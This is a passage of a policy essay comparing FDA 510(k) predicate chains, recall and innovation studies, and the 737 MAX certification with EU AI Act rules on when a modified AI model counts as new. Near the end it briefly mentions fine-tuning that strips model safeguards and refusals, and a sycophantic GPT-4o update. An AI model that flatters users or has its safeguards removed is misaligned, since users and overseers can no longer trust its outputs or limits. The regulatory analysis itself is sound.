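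Some news coverage applied that percentage to all 156 devices, but the researchers could identify predicates for only 127, of which 56 had a recalled predicate. The share of all 156 could range from 36%, if none of the other 29 had a recalled predicate, to 54%, if all of them did.

The percentage doesn't measure risk because the sample consists entirely of devices that failed. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. To measure risk, Kadakia and colleagues compared descendants of recalled predicates with descendants of matched controls, and found that the first group had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

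This large increase applies to a small baseline risk. In another study, about 0.8% of 510(k) devices had a Class I recall within two to twelve years of clearance. If the controls were similar, a risk 6.4 times as high would be about 5%, and about 19 out of 20 devices with a recalled predicate would not have such a recall.

In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, and counted their Class I and Class II recalls through 2020. Companies recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%.

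About 94% of the devices cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. Only 0.8%, around 280 devices, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. These devices were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none, which would raise an average device's risk from about 11% to about 21%. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 15.8 points. Devices with more predicates were also recalled somewhat more often. This is consistent with the ASR hip and its borrowed features, but complicated devices may also need more predicates and break more often.

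Everhart and colleagues found that a device whose newest predicate was one standard deviation older had a recall probability 0.78 points lower. This result is harder to explain if drift from old, untested products is the main problem, because one might then expect older predicates to be a bad sign.

One explanation is that an old predicate's defects have had time to appear. The three recalled meshes all looked acceptable for years, and a company that chose a predicate less than a year after it reached the market could not have known about such defects. An old predicate also shortens the chain of comparisons. A company that compares its 2015 device directly with one from 2000 doesn't have to rely on four or five comparisons in between.

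The link between older predicates and fewer faults may have nothing to do with the choice of predicate. Simple products change slowly, so they tend to have old predicates, and they may also have few faults. The study measured the age of a device's immediate predicates, not its distance from the start of the chain, so it doesn't directly test drift. It does count against a blanket ban on old predicates.

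According to MedTech Dive, Kadakia and colleagues want stronger safeguards against bad predicates, while Everhart and colleagues say regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules.

### Whether the predicate causes the recall

A ventilator usually has another ventilator as its predicate. Ventilators are complicated, patients depend on them, and a fault can kill. So if both devices end up with a Class I recall, the second did not necessarily inherit its fault from the first.

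Differences in recall rates between medical specialties can alone produce a large relative risk of recall for devices with recalled predicates. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), 41 of 1,196 510(k) devices in anesthesia had a Class I recall, against 6 of 5,375 in orthopedics. If every device had a predicate from its own specialty, predicates had the same recall rates, and no defect ever passed from one device to another, about 3.0% of devices with a recalled predicate in the two specialties combined would have a recall themselves, against 0.7% of the others. That is a relative risk of 4.3.

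Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls, which should remove some of this effect. How much depends on how closely the controls resembled the recalled predicates. Matching a ventilator with another ventilator would remove most of it, but matching it with a different kind of device from the same year would remove very little.

Eric Henry, who advises device companies at the law firm King & Spalding, raised a different objection in Schmitt's report. A company may have corrected a recalled predicate by the time another company copies it. A recall can also result from a change made after the new device had used the predicate, so the fault might not be in the part of the design that the two devices share. Henry still advised manufacturers to monitor their products' predicates for problems.

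Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. The ASR's failure rate became known because Australia and Britain keep registries of artificial joints. Widely used devices generate more reports than rare ones, and a company whose predicate has just been recalled will probably examine its own product more closely. This would make recalls cluster in families of devices even if defects did not.

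Manufacturers sometimes misclassify the events they report. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reread 1,841 reports of problems with AI-enabled devices and label each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. The model's label differed from the manufacturer's in 119 reports. In a sample of these, human reviewers who had a preference chose the model's label 88% of the time. One manufacturer had filed a patient's death during a scan as an injury. Other reports overstated the harm, and the reviewers unanimously downgraded three reported deaths to malfunctions.

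Inheritance is still plausible, because an engineer who copies a predicate's design will copy its weaknesses too, unless somebody has found them. But we can't tell from the recall studies how much of the higher risk comes from copying.

### Recalls after full approval

Dubin and colleagues followed every device that the FDA cleared or originally approved from 2008 to 2017, until the end of 2019. They found more recalls among devices that went through premarket approval than among cleared devices. One might expect the opposite if light review let dangerous products through.

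| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

This does not show that stricter review makes devices worse. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so the two groups would have had different recall rates even under the same review. Approved devices also have more follow-up studies, which find more faults.

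The two columns also count devices differently. A 510(k) device that changes significantly gets a new clearance and counts as another device, but a recall caused by a supplement goes on the record of the original approval. One approved "device" may therefore cover several versions. An earlier study found nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval in nine years and put the chance of a Class I recall at 0.45%. Dubin and colleagues, who found a chance more than ten times as high, suspect that the earlier study counted supplements as devices.

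About 97% of recalled devices came through the 510(k) pathway, but this doesn't show that the pathway leads to more recalls, because 99% of all the devices in the study also came through it.

A device can also drift after a strict review, through small changes made in supplements to its approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) tracks 373 approved devices and their 10,776 supplements. The typical device received 2.5 supplements a year. Two-thirds of supplements concerned manufacturing processes, and only about 1% were of the kind that requires clinical data. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall.

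The Sprint Fidelis and the Riata, two wires that connect implanted defibrillators to the heart, reached patients through supplements to approvals that the FDA had given earlier devices in the mid-1990s. Their makers recalled the Sprint Fidelis in 2007 and the Riata in 2011, after hundreds of thousands of people had received the wires and several had died.

Those cases are clear, but the 28% is less so. When doctors use a device more, the company has more reason to modify it and users have more chances to find its faults. A device with problems may also need more modifications to fix them. The paper states that the study can't prove causation.

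*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 high-risk devices that received original FDA approval from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them, more than a third, had had a serious recall, including 20 with a Class I recall. RAPS reports that about 72% of the recalls had causes that predated approval, such as design faults. So the faults were usually present during review, but the median recall came 2.6 years after approval, and the typical main trial had lasted only six to nine months.

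Better trials may help reduce recalls. Class I recalls followed a third of approvals based on a single group of patients with no controls, but only 6.3% of those based on a trial with a control group treated at the same time. Some of this gap probably reflects the devices themselves, because life-supporting devices had far more Class I recalls and are often hard to test in controlled trials.

About 30% of the devices were the first of their kind. RAPS mentions no significant difference in recalls between these and the rest, though a sample of 193 would have revealed only a fairly large difference.

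## Whether review rules change what companies build

Review rules can influence what a company builds even if reviewers never reject anything, because a long review delays revenue and costs money. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that because 510(k) review is easier, manufacturers have a reason to make modest design changes instead of revolutionary ones. The logic is simple, but the center offers no data to support it.

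### The incentive as a formula

Suppose a company can afford only one project. For each option it calculates:

V·e^(−rt) − C

V is what the product will be worth at release, after development costs. The review takes t years and costs C. The yearly discount rate r reflects how much less the company values money it has to wait for. The company picks the option with the larger result.

Suppose a company discounts future value at a continuous annual rate of r = 0.15. An update to an existing product is worth 100, and its review takes three months and costs 2. A new design is worth 125, and its review takes a year and costs 15. After discounting for the delay and subtracting the cost of review, the update is worth 94.3 and the new design 92.6. The company therefore builds the update, even though the new design would be worth 25% more without the delay and cost of review.

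| Review | Update | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Light for the update, heavy for the new design | 94.3 | 92.6 |
| Light for both | 94.3 | 118.4 |
| Heavy for both | 71.1 | 92.6 |

The new design wins by more than 20 if both products get the same review, whether light or heavy. In this example, it loses only because its review has both a longer delay and a higher cost, and it would still win if only one of them were higher.

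The result also depends on the company's discount rate. A company with cheap capital and a 5% rate would build the new design (103.9 against 96.8), while a start-up whose investors want 30% a year would build the update (90.8 against 77.6).

In practice, C is much more than the FDA's fee. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage device firms, in which the average cost of meeting FDA requirements was $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval. The firms reported their own costs, and the devices differed in risk as well as novelty.

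An update may also have a higher V for reasons unrelated to review, since customers already know the product and the factory already makes it. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where t or C changed but V did not.

### The delay for being first

Ariel Dora Stern, then an economist at Harvard Business School, measured t for the first device of its kind. Her paper, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), found that such devices spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months more, in the approval process than the devices that followed them. She estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. At the 15% discount rate from the example, it would reduce the product's value by almost 9%.

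The study used 847 premarket approvals from 1977 to 2007 across 249 product codes (the FDA's categories for types of device), according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Pioneers and followers both needed premarket approval, and the pioneers still waited longer. Because the study covers only premarket approvals, it doesn't measure the gap between the 510(k) and De Novo routes.

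Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to technological novelty, which counts against the obvious explanation that reviewers need time to understand new technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives her example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code, and they were also delayed, even though the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for 15 years. Stern suspected "something more administrative", possibly in the classification process, according to The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy*.

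A company with the first device in a category doesn't know which data to collect, and the FDA doesn't know how to assess the data it gets. Published guidance seems to help with both problems. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that, for nine devices Stern studied, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA issued guidance. The reduction was 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents but only 2.8 for heart valves. Reviewers would probably have become somewhat faster with practice anyway, but if guidance accounts for most of the reduction, a regulator could cut much of the delay without asking for less evidence.

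Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the work, Stern (2014) found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. FDAnews reports that small companies made up 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% in drugs, where early entrants have had an advantage in review.

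The formula predicts this for firms with expensive capital. But a new device category also needs clinical trials, a sales force and doctors willing to learn a new procedure, which might keep small firms away even if review were instant. Stern's sample contains only devices that the FDA approved, so it can't show which projects companies gave up or never started.

Being first to market still has advantages. A reader on the research-video site of IGERT, a doctoral training program, asked Stern whether time alone on the market might offset the slower approval, and she answered "absolutely". She argued that the delay shortens that time for devices, while the drug approval process lengthens it.

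### When the FDA lightened its review

The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device into a class with lighter review. Because the review changes while the technology and customers stay the same, these moves come close to an ideal experiment. Rogers studied moves between 1980 and 2015, excluding those that companies had petitioned for. He compared the affected devices with three sets of controls: devices with similar earlier records that the FDA never moved, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA moved later. The affected devices and the controls had followed similar trends in the decade before the moves.

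Twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, which changed their review from premarket approval to the 510(k) process. Before the move, a typical device type had about eight new patents and one new device submission a year. Afterwards, both rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the controls. The number of companies making their first FDA submission rose by 600%, though from only one per device type every ten years.

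Submissions jumped immediately, probably because companies had finished products, some already on sale in Europe, that hadn't been worth taking through premarket approval. Patents rose slowly, which suggests that companies also began new research.

The companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The difference is large even though the first group started from a low base. Rogers found that experience was unrelated to firm size in his data. Knowing how to get through a review seems to be an advantage in its own right.

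Other device types moved from Class II to Class I, where most devices don't need a 510(k). Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred controls. Removing the 510(k) therefore seems to have mattered less than replacing premarket approval with it.

Rogers provides good evidence that lighter review leads companies to build more, but the evidence that it changes what they choose to build is weaker. If lighter review in one category drew effort away from others, innovation should have fallen in similar device types, and Rogers found no such decline. He attributes this to specialization, since many device inventors are doctors who work in one narrow field. Investors are less specialized, so their money could have come from less similar device types. Rogers also studied only well-established device types, so he presents his results as evidence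 about improvements to existing technologies, not the emergence of radically new ones.

Serious adverse events showed no consistent, statistically significant change after devices moved from Class III to Class II, a better safety result than a defender of strict review might expect. The preferred comparison does, however, point to a rise in hospitalizations. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler described the adverse-event results for these moves in an earlier version of the paper as mixed in sign and "somewhat noisy".

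After the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers argues that lawsuits explain the improvement. Many 510(k) devices had substantial legal protection in the 1990s, and companies lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Larger companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily, improved more. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after that protection had ended, safety did not improve.

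The safety effect also depended on how long a device type had been in use. Rogers fitted a line to this relationship, and the effect changed from harm to benefit at about 30 years for moves out of Class III and 63 years for moves out of Class II. Those figures are rough, but the direction makes sense, because after several decades of use most of the ways a device can fail have already occurred.

### When testing makes a product worth more

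Review can also raise V, but the formula includes it only as a burden. A cardiologist choosing a stent, a small tube that holds open a heart artery, wants to know whether it works, and a trial can answer that question.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the American and European stent markets, using monthly prices and sales at hospitals from 2004 to 2013. European certifiers required evidence of safety. The FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, which often meant a large randomized trial. American doctors could choose from 11 stents on average, and European doctors from 39. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier.

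In return, Americans had better evidence. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents approved by the FDA, and those trials averaged 1,313 patients. For stents sold only in Europe, the share was 20%, and the trials averaged 280 patients.

European hospitals used the American evidence. While a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe became steadier and increased on average. Use of stents outside those trials showed neither change. The stents that entered American trials had looked better from the start, but doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups, so Grennan and Town conclude that information from the trials caused these changes.

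They then estimated that the total benefit for patients and manufacturers would be largest if trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, a length statistically indistinguishable from American policy. If doctors could learn as much from stents already in use as from trials, at no extra cost, shorter testing before release would become attractive, and the total benefit would rise by 15% to 18%.

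In the earlier example, the new design lost to the update by less than 2. It would win if a year of testing persuaded buyers to value it at 127.5 instead of 125. Heavy review therefore deters new designs less where buyers pay attention to the test results.

Stents are a favorable case because cardiologists follow the trials closely. They are Class III devices, so the study doesn't test the 510(k) pathway. The study also models which stents enter a market, not which ones companies decide to invent.

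### Whether the products are newer

More patents and devices don't necessarily mean more original ones, but Rogers found that after devices moved from Class III to Class II, new patents received two to three times as many citations from later patents and were worth twice as much, judging by stock prices. The largest growth was in areas such as catheters and coatings, which seems to be substantial improvement within known fields.

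A Chinese reform of drug review had less encouraging results. From 2015 the government cleared application backlogs and shortened waiting times. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found that applications to begin human trials surged in the drug categories where approval became faster. But the drugs were little more innovative than before, as measured by whether they acted on new biological targets.

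Regulation can favor radical work over incremental work. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labor rules that impose extra costs on companies with 50 or more employees. They measured novelty through patents' later citations and wording, and found that the rules reduced only incremental innovation. They reason that a company willing to cross the threshold will aim for a large success, because a small one wouldn't cover the extra cost.

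Labor rules aren't product review, but the comparison is useful. A burden that is the same for every project is hardest on small ones. The 510(k) pathway, by contrast, is easier on small changes, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes encouraging incremental innovation as the pathway's purpose.

Small changes also dominate under premarket approval, where supplements far outnumber original approvals. Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data* reports that about 37% of supplements for pacemakers and other implantable cardiac devices changed the design or materials at least slightly. Companies may favor small changes because supplements are easier than original approvals, or because pacemakers already worked and engineers kept improving them.

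Raising the burden for everybody also has drawbacks. Under the European Union's stricter device rules, more than half of companies have cut their product ranges and 17% have stopped making devices, according to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*. Those figures don't distinguish between old and new products that were abandoned.

Rogers comes closest to separating the effect of regulation from companies' ordinary commercial preferences, and his results cover both premarket approval and the 510(k). But neither he nor Stern observed companies choosing between a 510(k) for a familiar design and a De Novo request for a new one, so the claim that the pathway diverts companies from new designs is plausible but largely untested.

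### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers face a similar choice. In the United States, a new airliner design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while a modified design can use an amendment to an existing certificate. The FAA usually estimates that certification takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended one, though much of that time overlaps with development.

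The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. Under the FAA's changed product rule, a modified aircraft has to meet current safety standards, with broad exceptions. The maker can use older standards if the change isn't significant, for areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little to safety.

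Boeing used one of these exceptions for the cockpit alerts. The 737 lacks the central display that lists faults in order of urgency on newer airliners. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had estimated full compliance would cost more than $10 billion, and that the FAA had accepted its case for an exception.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor failed.

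In October 2018 and March 2019, this happened on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Reviewers had missed several problems with MCAS. In its early safety assessment, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that some FAA test staff knew about the increase but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognize a malfunction, and its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

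According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, Boeing employees worried in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on training. So the light treatment of MCAS resulted partly from the rules and partly from what Boeing withheld.

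It's much less clear that the certification rules made Boeing choose an update over a new aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new design when Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was ready to order hundreds of them. Boeing launched the MAX within months because a new aircraft would have taken years longer to develop. Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX with little retraining, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. Training requirements are also a kind of regulation, but competition with Airbus would have favored an update even if both designs had faced the same review.

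The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete, integrated function. The panel wanted regulators to assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate, which would limit design drift.

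The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event. Pilots now had to train in a simulator. The following month, Congress passed a law that tightened disclosure rules for safety-critical systems and required the FAA to begin revising how it certifies modified aircraft, paying attention to how changes interact with existing systems.

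The same law required modern crew alerts on any airliner that the FAA certified after December 2022. As the deadline approached, two more versions of the MAX were still waiting for certification, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. One argument for the exemption was that pilots would otherwise have to switch between different alert systems on nearly identical aircraft. This is a real safety concern, but it also makes an old design harder to retire as more versions of it are sold.

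Defenders of modified aircraft can point out that these planes keep parts already proven over millions of flights. The generation of 737s before the MAX was also a modification of the 1960s design, and it has one of the best safety records of any airliner, with roughly one fatal loss per ten million flights. New designs bring unknown faults. Boeing's 787, which had a new type certificate, entered service in 2011, and regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two batteries overheated. Boeing later acknowledged that its tests had underestimated the risk, according to a New York Times headline that Grennan and Town cite.

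The MAX is consistent with this defense, since MCAS was a new function and most of what Boeing carried over worked as it had before. But Boeing needed MCAS because it had put large engines on a low airframe, and the pilots had to deal with its failure using an alert system from an earlier era. The old parts' good record came from aircraft without MCAS, so no one could infer from it how those parts would work with MCAS.

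## How European rules separate an update from a new AI model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether a modified AI model counts as new based mainly on who modified it. If the original developer retrains a model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much it changes. If another company retrains it, the Commission looks at how much computation the retraining used.

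The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and releases it under its own name. The rules classify models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

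Most providers must document their models, and all need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

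### Updates by the original developer

The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pretraining run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. It reasons that developers constantly compress, merge and retrain their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

Whether a model counts as new depends only on whether the developer started pretraining again, not on its version number or architecture. Oddly, DeepSeek-V3.2 would count as a later stage of an older model despite its new attention mechanism, because DeepSeek built it from existing weights. GPT-5 would also count as a later stage if The Next Web is right that it had no new base model, while GPT-5.5 would count as new.

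In the Commission's consultation draft, a developer's own modifications could create a new model, but in the final version they never do, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to require new paperwork only for "distinct models", not every version. It argued that paperwork for each minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements. The Commission still expects providers to keep one set of documents up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

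Providers must still review an update that counts as the same model, because they have to assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks before key decisions. But the lifecycle rule temporarily favors updates to older models by giving their providers more time to comply. Providers that released a model before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies that deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. A developer that keeps updating an old base model seems to have two years longer than one that pretrains a new model, or one year longer counting from the start of enforcement.

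### The one-third rule for other companies

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the second company crosses the threshold roughly when it uses more than a third as much data as the first. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tune might cross a fixed one on a large model but not on a small one.

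Suppose company A trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP, which makes the threshold for modifications 10^25. If company B fine-tunes the model with 2×10^24 FLOP, about 7% of the original, it takes on no duties as a model provider. If B uses 1.2×10^25, or 40%, it becomes the provider of the modified model. Because A's model counted as a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's does too, and B has to notify the Commission and do its own risk assessment. If A did the same training itself, there would be no new model, and A would update its existing documents and assessment.

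B may not know how much compute A used. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a fallback threshold:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22, if it isn't

The fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary threshold. A fine-tune of 5×10^24 FLOP would make B a provider if A kept its compute secret, but not if A published it. For a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk line, the fallback is 50 times lower than the ordinary threshold. The Commission also accepts a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, so a modification that B reports as 8×10^24 FLOP might really have used 1.04×10^25 and crossed the line.

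The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. DeepSeek considered it unusual for post-training to use more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. A company that used 15% to modify someone else's model would still be less than halfway to the threshold.

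### What training compute misses

A small amount of training can greatly change a model's behavior. In experiments, fine-tuning has weakened models' safeguards using a tiny fraction of the compute from their original training. Changes to system prompts, filters and tools use no training compute.

The Commission's defense is that the original provider has usually considered these changes already. It set the threshold at the point where the original provider can no longer reasonably foresee how a modification would affect systemic risk. Below that point, the original provider is supposed to anticipate what others might do with its model. This is reasonable for common misuse, such as removing refusals. It works less well when a fine-tune has unintended side effects, because the original provider can't test for every dataset others might use.

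The threshold is also only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle treat a small fine-tune as significant if it made a model much more dangerous. But a company that has read the FAQ would have little reason to expect this. The trade association BSA (2025) objected to the draft for nearly the opposite reason, warning that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers.

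Whether systemic-risk duties apply can depend on who does the additional training. Suppose a model took 9×10^24 FLOP to train. If its developer adds another 2×10^24, the total passes 10^25 and the duties apply. If a different company adds the same amount, it has used only 22% of the original compute, so it normally doesn't become a provider, and nobody has systemic-risk duties for the larger model. The consultation draft would have added the two companies' compute together. *Key concerns* opposed this, arguing that companies might avoid minor safety modifications to stay below the threshold.

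The other gap resembles design drift. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they start from, total compute rises by a factor of 2.2, but none of them passes the one-third threshold. The Commission doesn't say in its guidelines whether later companies should measure against the first model in the chain instead.

### What makes a safe reference model

How much review a model needs depends largely on the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out commitments for systemic-risk models in its Safety and Security chapter. Before release, the developer has to identify and analyze the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the process. Qualified outside evaluators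 normally have to test the model too. The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

Appendix 2 of the chapter lightens these duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which the developer compares with a "safe reference model" separately for each systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

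A reference model has to meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the chapter was published, or have been through a full assessment, had acceptable risks and have its Model Report on file with the AI Office. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) dates the final text to July 10, 2025. A model already on the market by then therefore needs no assessment under the Code to serve as a reference.

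Under the second condition, the developer must know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code treats this condition as met for the developer's own models, which gives established companies an advantage. It does the same for another company's model if the developer has the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment.

The third condition is that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For a model released before the chapter, this condition is the main protection against using a dangerous model as the reference.

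### What makes a model similarly safe

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own. First, after identifying the risks, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. For example, if the reference model can only answer questions and the new one can operate a laboratory robot, the new model would probably fail this condition.

The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must also all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. This condition excludes most flagship updates, which developers usually release because they score higher. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model is much more likely to meet it.

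Finally, there must be no known differences, in architecture or anything else, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one. A new architecture can pass, but only if the developer can tell what the difference will do. The word "foreseeably" creates a problem because a developer that understands its new architecture poorly will foresee fewer dangers. Signatories are supposed to compensate for uncertainty with a wide safety margin.

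According to *Key concerns*, an earlier draft covered only "safely derived models", which a developer made from the reference model by fine-tuning, compression or similar methods. The final text doesn't require the new model to be derived from the reference model, so a developer could pretrain a model from scratch with a new architecture and still compare it with an old model.

### Which duties fall away

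If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to:

- arrange for outside evaluators to test it before release (Appendix 3.5)
- give independent evaluators free access to it after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5)
- send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified (Measure 7.6)
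- publish a summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2)

If all of a developer's models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The clause on similarly safe models mainly removes outside scrutiny and leaves most of the developer's own work in place. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before release even for these models, although developers can reuse parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still valid. The developer still has to run its own evaluations, monitor the model, report serious incidents and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

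Skipping outside evaluation probably doesn't save much time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and give a 20-business-day public call as an example of how to look for outside evaluators. Doing one after the other would take about two months. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can proceed without outside evaluators, as long as it accounts for the added uncertainty.

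For updates to a model already on the market, Measure 7.6 matters more than Appendix 2. The developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change materially undermines its case for the model's safety. Such changes can include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer, so the measure covers many changes that a compute threshold would not. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. But the developer decides whether a change is material, much as a device maker decides whether a modification needs a new 510(k). OpenAI's own checks failed to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which suggests that a developer can easily misjudge this.

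A new architecture adds only one small duty for the developer, who must describe it to the AI Office if it materially improves efficiency or capabilities. The larger disadvantage is indirect, since the developer of a new base model has fewer earlier results to reuse.

### Compared with the 510(k) pathway

| | 510(k) pathway | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the comparison | The company, and the FDA must agree before sale | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
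| Older products accepted as references | Devices legally on sale before May 28, 1976 | Models on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 |
| Newer products accepted as references | Legally marketed devices, including those cleared by comparison | Models that have completed a full assessment |
| Test for new technology | It must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" | It must not foreseeably cause a material increase in risk |
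| Better performance than the reference | Allowed | Mostly disqualifies the model |
| What the company avoids | De Novo review or premarket approval | Outside evaluation, evaluator access, six-monthly reports and public summaries |
| If the reference later proves unsafe | Earlier clearances stand | The developer has six months to respond |

Appendix 2 favors incremental improvement less than the 510(k) pathway does. An AI developer loses the lighter treatment if its model becomes noticeably more capable in a relevant area, even when the architecture hasn't changed, while a device maker can improve on its predicate and keep the lighter review.

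However, Appendix 2 may allow something like a split predicate. Because developers compare models separately for each risk, nothing in it stops them from using one reference model for biological risk and another for cyberattacks, much as DePuy used different predicates for different features of its ASR hip. They would still have to judge the new model's overall risk.

### Whether comparisons can form a chain

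Appendix 2 seems to prevent long chains of comparison like the one behind the ASR hip, because it requires a full assessment of any reference model released since July 2025. But long chains could still form if a similarly safe model, which skips outside evaluation, counts as fully assessed.

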